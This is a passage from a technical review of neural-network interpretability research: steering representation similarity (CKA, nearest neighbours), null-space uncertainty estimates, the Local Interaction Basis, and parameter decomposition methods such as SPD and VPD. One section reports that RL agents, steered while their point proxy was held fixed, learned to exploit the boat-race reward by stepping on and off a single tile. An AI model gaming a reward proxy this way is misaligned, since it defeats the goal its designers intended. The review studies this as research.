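HNC can push the score below that of an untrained network because it lowers the score directly, and the score expected by chance is above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated layers have a positive expected CKA, which grows with the ratio of units to inputs. For two independent sets of 384 normally distributed features (the width of this transformer), 512 images give an average CKA of about 0.43. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers this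 figure, but taking the highest of 169 layer pairs raises it.

### How much depends on the measure

Two networks can compute the same function even when the CKA between their corresponding layers is low. Suppose a layer has 100 ReLU neurons with uncorrelated activations of equal variance. Multiplying one neuron's activation by a positive factor s and dividing its outgoing weights by s leaves the function unchanged, but the layer's CKA with the original falls to 0.80 for s = 3 and 0.20 for s = 10.

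*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving some of the inputs' activations far enough in one direction can greatly reduce CKA. Moving a single input's activations can be enough. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the network's output does not change.

Huang and colleagues therefore also used a nearest-neighbour score, the average fraction of an image's ten nearest neighbours that two layers share. This score also fell, even when they steered only CKA. When they steered the neighbour score itself, it ended lower than for every separately trained model but higher than for the untrained network, so the comparison with an untrained network holds only for CKA.

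The second score does not rule out a simple explanation for the drop. If one ignored direction becomes very large, it dominates the distances between images and changes their neighbours as well. The original information could still be present. A measure that ignores all invertible linear changes would help test this explanation. However, Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure gives the same score for all full-rank layers with at least as many units as there are images, so a useful test would need many more images than units.

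Huang and colleagues also examined the five pairs of images that each network represented as most similar. The changed network's pairs were still close in content and colour, but their similarity in spatial layout fell almost to chance. This suggests that the network's representation of spatial layout changed, though five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

### How much depends on the probe inputs

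The drop in similarity also appeared on photographs of places that HNC had not used. Agreement in predictions carried over less completely. For comparison, Huang and colleagues repeated the last stage of the original network's training with a different random seed. The networks steered by CKA agreed with the original at least about as well as these reruns. Those steered by the neighbour score agreed less well, matching about 85% of the original's predictions on ImageNet and 60% on sketches.

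In the neighbour-score experiments, the similarity fell further with larger probe sets, so small probe sets did not make the freedom look larger than it is. Larger sets also preserved accuracy better on other images. Huang and colleagues explain that a larger set constrains the network's function more tightly, so the walk can continue longer before reaching its loss ceiling.

Similarity scores between models can change with the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that how well these scores carry over from one dataset to another depends mainly on the training objective, and less on architecture or model size.

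### Holding the reward fixed instead

HNC can also use a looser constraint than preserving the outputs. Huang and colleagues steered agents trained by reinforcement learning towards different actions while keeping an estimate of the reward nearly fixed.

In the boat-race game, an agent should travel clockwise around a small track on which arrow tiles alternate with plain ones. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile clockwise, so circling the track earns 1 point every two moves. Stepping back off an arrow tile and onto it again earns the same, but the agent makes no progress around the track.

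Ten agents trained on actual progress all learned to circle the track. HNC then changed their behaviour while preserving their points, a proxy for progress. Three ended up stepping on and off a single tile, and their progress fell to zero. The exploit was therefore close to a well-behaved solution in weight space. We cannot infer from this how often ordinary training would move from one to the other.

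A different strategy can also work better when conditions change. In another task, a simulated fly follows an odour to its source. HNC found an agent that tracked the edge of the odour plume instead of heading straight into it. When the wind changed direction partway through, this agent reached the source more than twice as often as the original agent.

### Width and task difficulty

The share of flat directions rises with a network's width and falls with the number of classes, although the size of the probe set may explain part of this. Huang and colleagues also measured the curvature along the directions HNC followed, divided by the number of images and classes. This value was higher for tasks with more classes and lower for wider networks at all four cut-offs they tried.

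Harder tasks seem to leave less room to move without changing the outputs. But these cut-offs were fractions of the largest eigenvalue, so a network with a larger one could be moved along stiffer directions, which may explain part of the trend.

Huang and colleagues had earlier found that separately trained recurrent networks differ less from one another when they are larger. Together, the results suggest that larger networks have more nearby alternatives with the same outputs, but that training produces a narrower range of them.

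### Which claims describe the task

If an internal property of a network changes while the outputs stay the same, those outputs do not require that property. Finding the property in one trained network is then evidence about that network and how it was trained.

| Claim about a network | Result when outputs were held nearly fixed |
|---|---|
| Each memory is a fixed point | No longer true after a random walk |
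| The eight memories occupy separate regions | Still true after a random walk |
| The most similar images share a spatial layout | Nearly at chance after steering |
| The features predict activity in a monkey's visual cortex with a score of about 0.6 to 0.7 | Steering moved one model between 0.618 and 0.719 |

The second claim follows from the task. The output is a fixed function of the hidden state, so memories that need different outputs must have different hidden states. The first claim does not follow from the task, although someone who studied only the original networks could easily have thought it did.

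The last row concerns Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how well their features predict recorded brain activity. Scores within one model varied by more than the spread of 0.074 across seven architectures, but the range was only 0.039 on images and recording sites that the steering had not used.

A single network that produces the same outputs without a property shows that the outputs do not require it. If HNC finds no such network, the property might still be unnecessary, because HNC explores only the region around one solution. An accurate account of one network remains accurate even if another could do the same job differently, and someone auditing a particular model needs to know how that model works.

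### If networks are so free, why do they look alike?

Separately trained networks often have similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, and that wider networks had more similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow.

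HNC is consistent with this evidence, but it limits how we can explain it. Outputs do not determine how similar two models are. If they alone forced networks to be similar, it would be impossible to steer them apart. Huang and colleagues also steered the small vision transformer towards a larger one. This raised the two models' average CKA from 0.78 to 0.96, while the small model kept 96% of its predictions on the images used for steering and about 90% on others.

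Huang and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks may be similar because training finds only a narrow subset of the possible solutions. Steered walks are weak evidence for this, since they are designed to find unusual networks and do not show how common such networks are. Random walks are more informative. In the memory task, they produced networks about as different from the original, by CKA, as separately trained ones were, so on that measure the trained networks do not look unusually alike.

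Researchers also disagree about how much networks converge. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs between models to find the scores that chance would produce, including the effect of picking the best layers. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence under global measures such as CKA disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that only local structure converges, and finds that models also agree on larger-scale relations when the comparison is about which inputs are related rather than their exact distances.

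*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains how two models can share every nearest neighbour and still have low CKA. This can happen when both models rank all distances between inputs in the same order, but one stretches the long distances more than the other.

The experiments that steered the neighbour score are therefore the most relevant to convergence, because they change the kind of similarity that survives correction. In them, even this similarity fell below the level found between trained models. They also changed more predictions on other images than the CKA experiments did. This may be because neighbour relations are more closely tied to a network's wider behaviour, or because the two sets of experiments used different settings.

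### Using the freedom to measure uncertainty

Networks with the same outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere can show where the data don't determine the answer. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) uses this in a Bayesian method. It draws random changes to the weights, projects them onto the null space of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and adds each one to the trained weights to get a new network. The variance of these networks' predictions on an input measures uncertainty.

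In the earlier linear model f(x) = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃, with training inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), only c is free. Suppose c varies with variance 1.

| Input | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), in the training data | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0), a combination of training inputs | 0 |
| (0, 1, ½) | ¼ |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

In general, the variance is proportional to the squared length of the output gradient's component in the null space. For a real network, the predictions on the training data stay fixed only to first order. Unlike HNC, this method does not correct for the resulting drift.

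A common alternative, the Laplace approximation, lets the weights vary in every direction, though less in sharp ones. In the same example with a prior variance of 1, its predictions on the training input (1, 0, 0) have a variance of ½, so the sampled networks give different outputs on data they should fit exactly. Some variation is appropriate if the labels are noisy, a case Miani and colleagues leave open.

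Direct projection takes too much computation for a large dataset. With 50,000 images and ten classes, it requires inverting a matrix with 500,000 rows. Miani and colleagues instead project onto the null space of one small batch at a time, cycling through the batches repeatedly. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), each in its own batch, and the random change is (1, 1, 1). The first round of projections gives (−½, ½, 1) and the second gives (−¼, ¼, 1). The result approaches (0, 0, 1), which is null for both batches, and the error halves each round. One pass over the data takes about as much computation as one pass of training.

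For networks with many outputs, a less demanding version of the method preserves only the loss on each example. This frees more directions but reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.5% with this version but stayed at 89.4% with the version that preserves outputs. Huang and colleagues found a similar drop when they held only losses fixed.

Miani and colleagues tested whether the variance could identify images from an unfamiliar dataset. The scores below give the chance that an unfamiliar image receives higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The baseline uses the network's highest class probability.

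| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Baseline | Outputs preserved | Losses preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Digits (MNIST) | 0.714 | 0.861 | 0.914 |
| Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 0.800 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.966 |

The gain is large when the baseline is weak, and small otherwise. The guarantee of zero variance covers only the training images. New images of a familiar kind can also have some variance, so detection works only if unfamiliar images have more.

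Madras and colleagues had proposed a similar method, local ensembles, in 2020. It changes the weights in directions perpendicular to the sharpest Hessian eigenvectors. Miani and colleagues compared their method with others on a network trained on photographs of faces, with bald people left out. Their method scored 0.81 at detecting the missing group, against 0.71 for a set of separately trained networks. Local ensembles scored 0.79 and the Laplace approximation 0.80, but the differences between these two scores and 0.81 are within the variation between runs.

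## Rewriting a network's activations without redundant directions

If a network's internals can change while its outputs stay the same, some of its internal structure doesn't affect what it computes. Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing networks without this part. They hypothesize that a description that doesn't change when the weights move along flat directions will be easier to read than the raw weights. They also expect it to have sparser interactions, meaning that each variable in one layer affects fewer variables in the next. They conjecture that a complete description of this kind, accurate to a tolerance ε, would need only as many numbers as the effective parameter count at ε.

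Researchers already remove redundancy from attention heads by studying the product of the value and output matrices, which does not depend on how it is split into two factors. The hypothesis extends this idea to flat directions that depend on the data and the learned weights.

### Trading flat directions for missing interactions

Bushnaq and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof sketch for ReLU networks. The sketch covers linearly dependent activations and synchronised neurons, two of their three sources of redundancy.

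Suppose again that a₃ = a₁ + a₂ on every example, and that a neuron in the next layer has weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) on these activations. The weights (w₁ + w₃, w₂ + w₃, 0) give the same preactivation on the data, but a₃ no longer interacts with the neuron. Repeating this for every neuron in the next layer removes one interaction per neuron, matching the one flat direction per neuron that the dependence creates.

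For synchronised neurons, we can remove interactions by choosing new variables instead of new weights. Suppose two neurons always turn on together, and their activations are then h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂. The combinations h₁ − h₂ and 2h₂ − h₁ equal x₁ and x₂. Each new variable depends on one input instead of two, so two of the four interactions disappear, one for each flat direction that synchronisation adds to those from rescaling. A block of s synchronised neurons loses s² − s interactions in the same way, and we can repeat both steps layer by layer from the input to the output.

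The published argument assumes that this change of variables commutes with ReLU, which is not always true. At x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 3, both neurons are on, but the new variable for x₁ is negative, so a ReLU would set it to zero. The count still holds if a single on-off switch shared by the pair replaces the ReLU.

A more serious limit is that the proof guarantees a minimum number of missing interactions, but not that the rewritten network has fewer interactions than the original. For example, a neuron that depends only on a₃ has weights (0, 0, 1), which become (1, 1, 0), so it interacts with two variables instead of one. The procedure also requires the dependences and synchronisation to be exact, which they rarely are in trained networks.

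### Are modular networks more degenerate?

A network would be easier to understand if it consisted of modules (parts with few connections between them), because one could study each module separately. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that degeneracy favours modular networks.

If two modules share no variables, moving along a flat direction in one cannot affect whether a direction in the other is flat, so the free dimensions of the two modules add up. If a variable v in one module feeds into the other, only the flat directions that leave v unchanged are guaranteed to stay independent of the other module. Each such variable adds a constraint, so more connections between modules should mean a higher effective parameter count.

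A network with four weights illustrates both the argument and the gap in it. One module computes v = a·x₁ and y₁ = b·v. The other computes y₂ = c·x₂ + w·v, where w is the weight linking the two modules. Suppose a, b and c are all 1.

| Link w | Effective parameters if w is fixed | Effective parameters if w can vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate modules) | 2 | 3 |
| 1 (linked modules) | 3 | 3 |

If w is fixed at 0, a can grow while b shrinks without changing either output, but if w is fixed at 1, the same move changes y₂. If w can vary, it can shrink along with b, which makes the direction flat again and removes the advantage of separate modules.

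Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their argument leaves out directions that change the links between modules, so they do not conclude that modular networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts. They say they know of no compelling reason for non-modular networks to have a compensating advantage. In the four-weight example, the counts are equal without such an advantage. The example is tiny and its flat direction is a rescaling, so it doesn't settle what happens in larger networks. Even if the argument held, there might be few modular solutions with low loss for training to find.

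The same reasoning gives a rule for comparing strong and weak links. At tolerance ε, a link with a weight below about √ε has no noticeable effect. A link with a larger weight w removes a number of free dimensions roughly proportional to log(w/√ε), if the links act independently. For example, if ε = 0.0001, then √ε = 0.01, so in base-10 logarithms a link of weight 1 counts as 2 and a link of weight 0.1 counts as 1. Two links of weight 0.1 therefore connect the modules as much as one link of weight 1. To look for modules, one would divide the network to minimize the sum of these logarithms over the links between parts.

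### How the Local Interaction Basis works

To get a method that tolerates approximate dependences, Bushnaq and colleagues make the same two independence assumptions as K-FAC. They then look for directions in each layer that simplify both the activations and the gradients. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turn this into an algorithm and test it:

1. Collect the activations of each chosen layer over a dataset, subtract their means, and find the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.
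2. Drop the components with almost no variance and scale the others to a variance of 1, which is called whitening. After whitening, one can rotate the variables without making them correlated.
3. Work backwards from the last layer, where the features are just the principal components. For each earlier layer, compute the derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened variables on every example. Stack these into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors, which rank directions by how strongly the next layer responds to them.
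4. Rotate the variables to these directions, drop those with almost no effect, and multiply each of the others by its singular value. The results are the layer's features.
5. Draw an interaction graph with a node for each feature and an edge for each pair of features in adjacent layers.

For example, suppose a layer has four principal components with standard deviations 10, 3, 1 and 0. The last one has no variance, so step 2 drops it and turns the others into u₁, u₂ and u₃. Let the next layer's features be

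y₁ = 2u₂ + 2u₃ and y₂ = u₂ − u₃

The derivatives are (0, 2, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and the squared singular values are 8, 2 and 0. Step 4 drops u₁, which has the most variance but no effect. The new features are 2u₂ + 2u₃ and u₂ − u₃, and each connects to one feature in the next layer, which reduces the number of interactions from four to two.

In a network without nonlinearities, the method always reduces the interactions to one-to-one connections like these. With nonlinearities, the derivatives differ between inputs, and there is no proof that the chosen directions give the sparsest interactions.

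The result also doesn't depend on the starting coordinates. If the singular values are distinct, applying any invertible matrix to a layer's activations and its inverse to the next weights leaves the features the same, apart from their signs. Principal components, by contrast, can change when a single neuron is rescaled.

Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients to measure the strength of an edge between two features in adjacent layers. On each example, they multiply the first feature's value by the average derivative of the second with respect to the first, taken along the straight line from zero to the actual activations. The edge strength is the root mean square of these products over the dataset. To measure sparsity, they remove the weakest edges first and count how many must remain for the network to keep a set level of performance.

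The algorithm handles dependences among activations and among gradients, but it does not handle synchronised neurons, which the proof sketch covers. Testing the algorithm therefore only partly tests the hypothesis.

### Results on small networks

The first test used modular addition, where a network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder of their sum after division by 113. Earlier work had found that transformers solve this task with waves of a few frequencies, so the results could be checked against a known mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers from different random starting points, and all reached 100% accuracy on new pairs. They then compared their method with plain principal components.

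| Measure | Principal components | Local Interaction Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently irrelevant features after attention, five networks | 14 | 3 |
| Features at least 90% explained by one wave, five networks | 68 | 74 |
| The same, without one unusual network | 63 | 61 |
| Networks in which this basis needed fewer edges across attention | 0 | 5 |
| Networks in which this basis needed fewer edges across the fully connected block | 2 | 3 |

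The first row is evidence that the method achieves its main purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues manually checked the first 25 features in each network and counted a feature as apparently irrelevant if it had incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They call this a rough measure and expect some false positives. The other rows show no consistent gain in readability and mixed results for sparsity. An automatic search for modules separated the frequencies well in the network chosen as the simplest of the five, but not reliably in the others.

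They also tried the original version of the method, which uses derivatives of the final outputs instead of the next layer's features. They give figures for only one network, a transformer, where the original version needed 131 edges in one part and 82 in the other, compared with 133 and 82 for the local version.

The results were better on CIFAR-10. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, which reached 46.6% to 48.4% accuracy. The Local Interaction Basis needed fewer edges than principal components did in every layer of every network. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of its original value, although 3,600 are possible between the hidden layers.

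Along one path of strong edges, a single direction at each layer carried nearly all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, whereas principal components spread it over several. Used alone as a classifier, the final layer's direction had a 0.932 probability of correctly ranking a random animal-vehicle pair, compared with 0.946 for the whole network.

The animal-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the direction might have served another function too. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues set its value on each image to the average for the image's true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

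This is good evidence that later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles. It is weaker evidence that the direction has no other function, because the intervention also gives the network information about which five of the ten classes are possible. That information could hide some of the damage from removing a second function. Using the average for the category the network predicted would be a fairer check.

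### Results on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied the method to GPT2-small, which has 12 layers with internal vectors of length 768, and to TinyStories-1M, which has 8 layers with vectors of length 64.

In GPT2-small, the first four features track a token's position in the text, which explains about 97% of their variance. Most of the other features examined had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, but also to text that fit neither category. Another responded most to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, which was little help in understanding the inputs that activated it moderately. Principal components gave very similar results, so the extra rotation did not make the features easier to interpret.

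The interactions also stayed dense. In either basis, removing 80% to 95% of the edges raised the loss by 0.1, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider a large increase. Between two sets of 768 features, the remaining 5% to 20% would be roughly 30,000 to 120,000 edges. The Local Interaction Basis needed slightly fewer edges than principal components in most fully connected blocks and some early attention layers, but the differences were noisy. Bushnaq and colleagues found no sign of modules.

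### Why the method failed on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A new basis for a 768-dimensional space has at most 768 directions, so it cannot give more than 768 features a direction each.

The algorithm can fail when a layer has more features than dimensions. Suppose three features lie in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, with one active at a time and each active equally often. The activations then vary equally in all directions, so their principal components are arbitrary. Suppose also that the next layer has three ReLU neurons, each aligned with one feature. When a feature is active, its neuron receives 1 and the other two receive −½ and stay off. Averaged over the data, the derivatives also single out no direction, so neither step of the algorithm can find the features,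 even though each feature has its own neuron in the next layer.

Features that are active on few inputs cause problems even without superposition. If two perpendicular features are equally strong, equally rare and equally important to the next layer, the averages again do not single out any direction. Edge strengths are also averages. An edge with strength 1 on one token in 10,000 and zero elsewhere has a root mean square of 0.01, so the sparsity test would remove it before an edge with a constant strength of 0.02. These problems are one reason to decompose weights instead of activations.

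A shortage of data may explain some of the weak results. Bushnaq and colleagues computed the derivatives for GPT2-small from only 512,000 tokens because of the computation required. They used 10 million tokens for TinyStories-1M, where the Local Interaction Basis was consistently sparser than principal components in both attention and fully connected blocks. Either the extra data or the smaller model could explain this. But the features in TinyStories-1M were no more interpretable, so more data alone would probably not fix the method. They add that even raising the share of removable edges in GPT2-small from 80% to 90% would not have met their goals.

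### Are neurons readable without a new basis?

*The Local Interaction Basis* assumes that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis because many respond to multiple unrelated things. Several studies from 2026 challenge this assumption.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that the neurons in a transformer's fully connected blocks are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, the most common response to superposition, is a second network trained to describe activations using a few entries from a large dictionary.

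Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for voyages in general and steam engines. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

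The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests how well short descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given a neuron's description, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that activate the neuron. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated roles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, disagree with earlier work partly because they examine what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software, for John the Ripper, and one about the Bible, for the Gospel writer. The neuron would seem arbitrary if one looked only at what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about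 1% of the time or less.

These findings are compatible with the failure on GPT2-small, because the two lines of work examine different parts of a transformer. The Local Interaction Basis was applied to the inputs of each block and to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The neuron studies concern the hidden units inside the fully connected blocks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. For instance, in the example with three features, two dimensions carry the features and three neurons read them out separately.

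The counts of flat directions also suggest why neurons might be the more natural unit. As shown earlier, only rescaling or permuting the neurons of a ReLU layer always preserves the function. In the residual stream, by contrast, one can rotate the vector and the weights that read and write it with little restriction. Describing a network by its neurons therefore already avoids most of the arbitrariness in the choice of basis. The neuron findings count against the premise that neurons are unreadable, but not against the invariance hypothesis itself, because a description by neurons still contains the redundancy from dependent activations and synchronised neurons.

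Even when individual neurons are readable, their interactions may not be sparse. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many expert blocks, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two models with expert blocks, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens between experts. Even if every neuron had a clear description, explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model processes a single token would mean covering hundreds of thousands of them.

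## Finding structure from weights that matter only for some inputs

Only some of a language model's neurons matter for any one token, and which ones matter changes from token to token. The null directions described so far don't capture this because they have to be flat on the whole dataset. Many more directions are flat on part of the data, and the inputs where a direction matters can indicate what it is for.

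### Free on one task, needed on another

Take a network with two tasks and four weights, all equal to 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = b·a·x₁ + d·c·x₂

Task A has the input (1, 0) and task B has the input (0, 1).

| Inputs | Sharp directions | Null directions |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 3: rescaling a against b, changing c, changing d |
| Task B | 1 | 3: rescaling c against d, changing a, changing b |
| Both | 2 | 2: the two rescalings |

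On task A, c and d can take any values, including zero for both. Averaging over all inputs hides this freedom. It also understates directions that matter only for a rare task, just as it understated rare interactions in the Local Interaction Basis. If task B makes up 1% of the data, the average curvature along its sharp direction drops from 2 to 0.02.

Different tasks can use the same weights. Suppose a linear neuron has weights (3, 1), task A's inputs are multiples of (1, 1), and task B's are multiples of (1, −1). Both weights matter for both tasks. But (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which affects the output only on task A, and (1, −1), which affects it only on task B. Finding this structure requires searching over directions in weight space instead of individual weights.

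### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turn this search into an optimisation problem. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a network's weights θ into components P₁, P₂, and so on, each a vector as long as θ. The components must add up to θ, only a few of them should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and has low rank in each.

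The three demands have to be applied together. A single component containing the whole network satisfies the first two but is not simple. One component per weight satisfies the first and third, but the network would need many of them for every input. In the four-weight network, the best compromise is one component for a and b and another for c and d.

APD trains the components with three losses:

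1. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
2. The minimality loss uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on an input. It keeps the k components with the largest estimates, runs the network with only their sum as its weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. In the experiments, k is an average over a batch of inputs.
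3. The simplicity loss adds up s^p over the singular values s of the active components' weight matrices, with p between 0 and 1.

Penalising the sum of the singular values raised to a power p below 1 favours low rank. With p = ½, a matrix with one nonzero singular value of 4 has a penalty of 2, while a matrix with the same Frobenius norm and two nonzero singular values of 2.83 has a penalty of 3.36.

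Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The first network compresses 5 features into 2 numbers, or 40 into 10, and then reconstructs them. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the columns are the expected components. Standard matrix factorisations cannot find them. In the 5-feature version, for example, the matrix has rank 2, so it has at most two singular directions for five columns. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were 6% to 11% too short.

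The second network computes 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function. Deleting half of the components had little effect if the components for the active inputs remained, and a large effect if they were deleted. Some components also computed part of a second function. This happened more often in a third network, which spreads the same task over two layers.

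These tests show that APD can recover an expected answer, but they could not reveal anything new about a network. The method also needed extensive tuning. Researchers have to choose the number k in advance, although nobody knows the right value for a real network. Each component takes as much memory as the network itself.

### Random deletions in place of attributions

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a method, SPD, that removes both obstacles. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. For a 768 by 768 matrix, each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can still separate features in superposition.

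SPD replaces k and the gradient estimates with a trained function that gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact and one with g = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. SPD penalises any resulting change in the network's output, and a separate penalty pushes every g towards zero.

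The partial deletions matter because subcomponents can cancel. Suppose one adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so a test that deletes all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once would miss that each one affects the output. Random deletions can catch this, because deleting only one of the two changes the output by 5. SPD therefore requires more than null directions. The output has to stay the same throughout a box in weight space with one edge for each unneeded subcomponent, running from the full subcomponent to its complete deletion.

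| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 numbers, length of components relative to the true columns | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 features in 10 numbers, the same | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 5 features in 2 numbers, with an extra identity matrix | Failed | 7 subcomponents, as expected |
| 100 functions, output matrix | 100 components | 1 component of rank 50 |
| 102 functions over three layers | Struggled | Succeeded |

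The fourth row suggests that wrong results can go unnoticed even in toy tests. The researchers had not known the right answer for the output matrix, and APD's result of about one component per function looked plausible. Bushnaq and colleagues now think it was wrong and attribute it to a poor choice of k. When they set SPD's importance penalty too high, SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function. The reconstruction error rose at the same time, which gives a way to notice the problem.

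The results for two and three layers also varied with the random seed. A rank-50 component has no unique set of 50 subcomponents, because many sets of rank-one matrices have the same sum. Someone also has to group the subcomponents into components afterwards. The right groups were obvious in the toy networks but are not in a real network.

### A decomposed language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a whole language model, a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights, though they left out its embedding matrices. Earlier work had applied SPD to a single layer of GPT2-small.

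The new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the deletions that do the most damage, because random sampling seldom finds them. It also adds a penalty that discourages giving one subcomponent two unrelated jobs. The penalty for a subcomponent needed n times in a batch is n·log₂(1 + n). Splitting the jobs of a subcomponent needed 1,000 times between two that are each needed 500 times therefore reduces the total penalty from about 9,970 to about 8,970.

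VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available and used 9,972 of them. On average, a token needed 205. The next table shows how well the model predicted text when parts were deleted. The last column gives the share of the original model's total training compute that had been used when it had the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
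| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus random parts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore describe a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training, and they leave out much of what the original learned later.

Researchers usually describe attention one head at a time, and this model has a typical "previous-token head", which attends mostly to the token just before the current one. VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that produce this behaviour together, and both have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the interaction between them eliminated most of the attention to recent tokens in every head that showed it. Previous-token behaviour was already well known, but analysing each head separately would not have shown that a single pair of subcomponents drives it across the layer.

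In a second demonstration, the team edited one subcomponent by hand to change which emoticon the model writes. The edit worked, but not as well as an ordinary fine-tuned adapter, and the team says it picked the example because it looked easy.

### Comparisons with transcoders

The main baseline is the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network trained to imitate one of the model's fully connected blocks. When each method used its usual training loss, VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts. That comparison favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on the output of each block. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave both methods the same objectives, VPD no longer had a lower loss. It still performed better when test conditions differed from training conditions.

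The researchers also measured how easy the parts are to interpret. They gave a language model several passages that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

VPD's clearest advantage is that the number of subcomponents it finds depends little on how many it is allowed. A count meant to describe the network should not depend on a setting of the method. As the researchers raised the capacity from half to four times the original, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972). By contrast, the number of active transcoder units grew roughly in proportion to capacity, because transcoders kept splitting broad units into narrower ones.

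The figure of 205 per token doesn't include the computation used to choose the subcomponents. The function that assigns importances is a transformer whose published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. Its input is the whole passage, including tokens after the current one, which the model under study can't access. Some of the information about how the model handles an input may therefore be contained in this function's choices. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They note that training directly on the output of the needed subcomponents alone could make that output almost perfect without capturing more of the model's computation.

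### Are the unneeded weights really free?

We must be able to remove the unneeded subcomponents in any combination without changing the output, because a lookup table could pass a weaker test. For each training input, one could invent a component that gives the right output on that input alone, then add one last component to make the sum correct. Each input would need only one component, but the components wouldn't explain how the network works. This decomposition passes if we delete all the unneeded components at once, but fails if we leave some of them in, because they interfere with the output.

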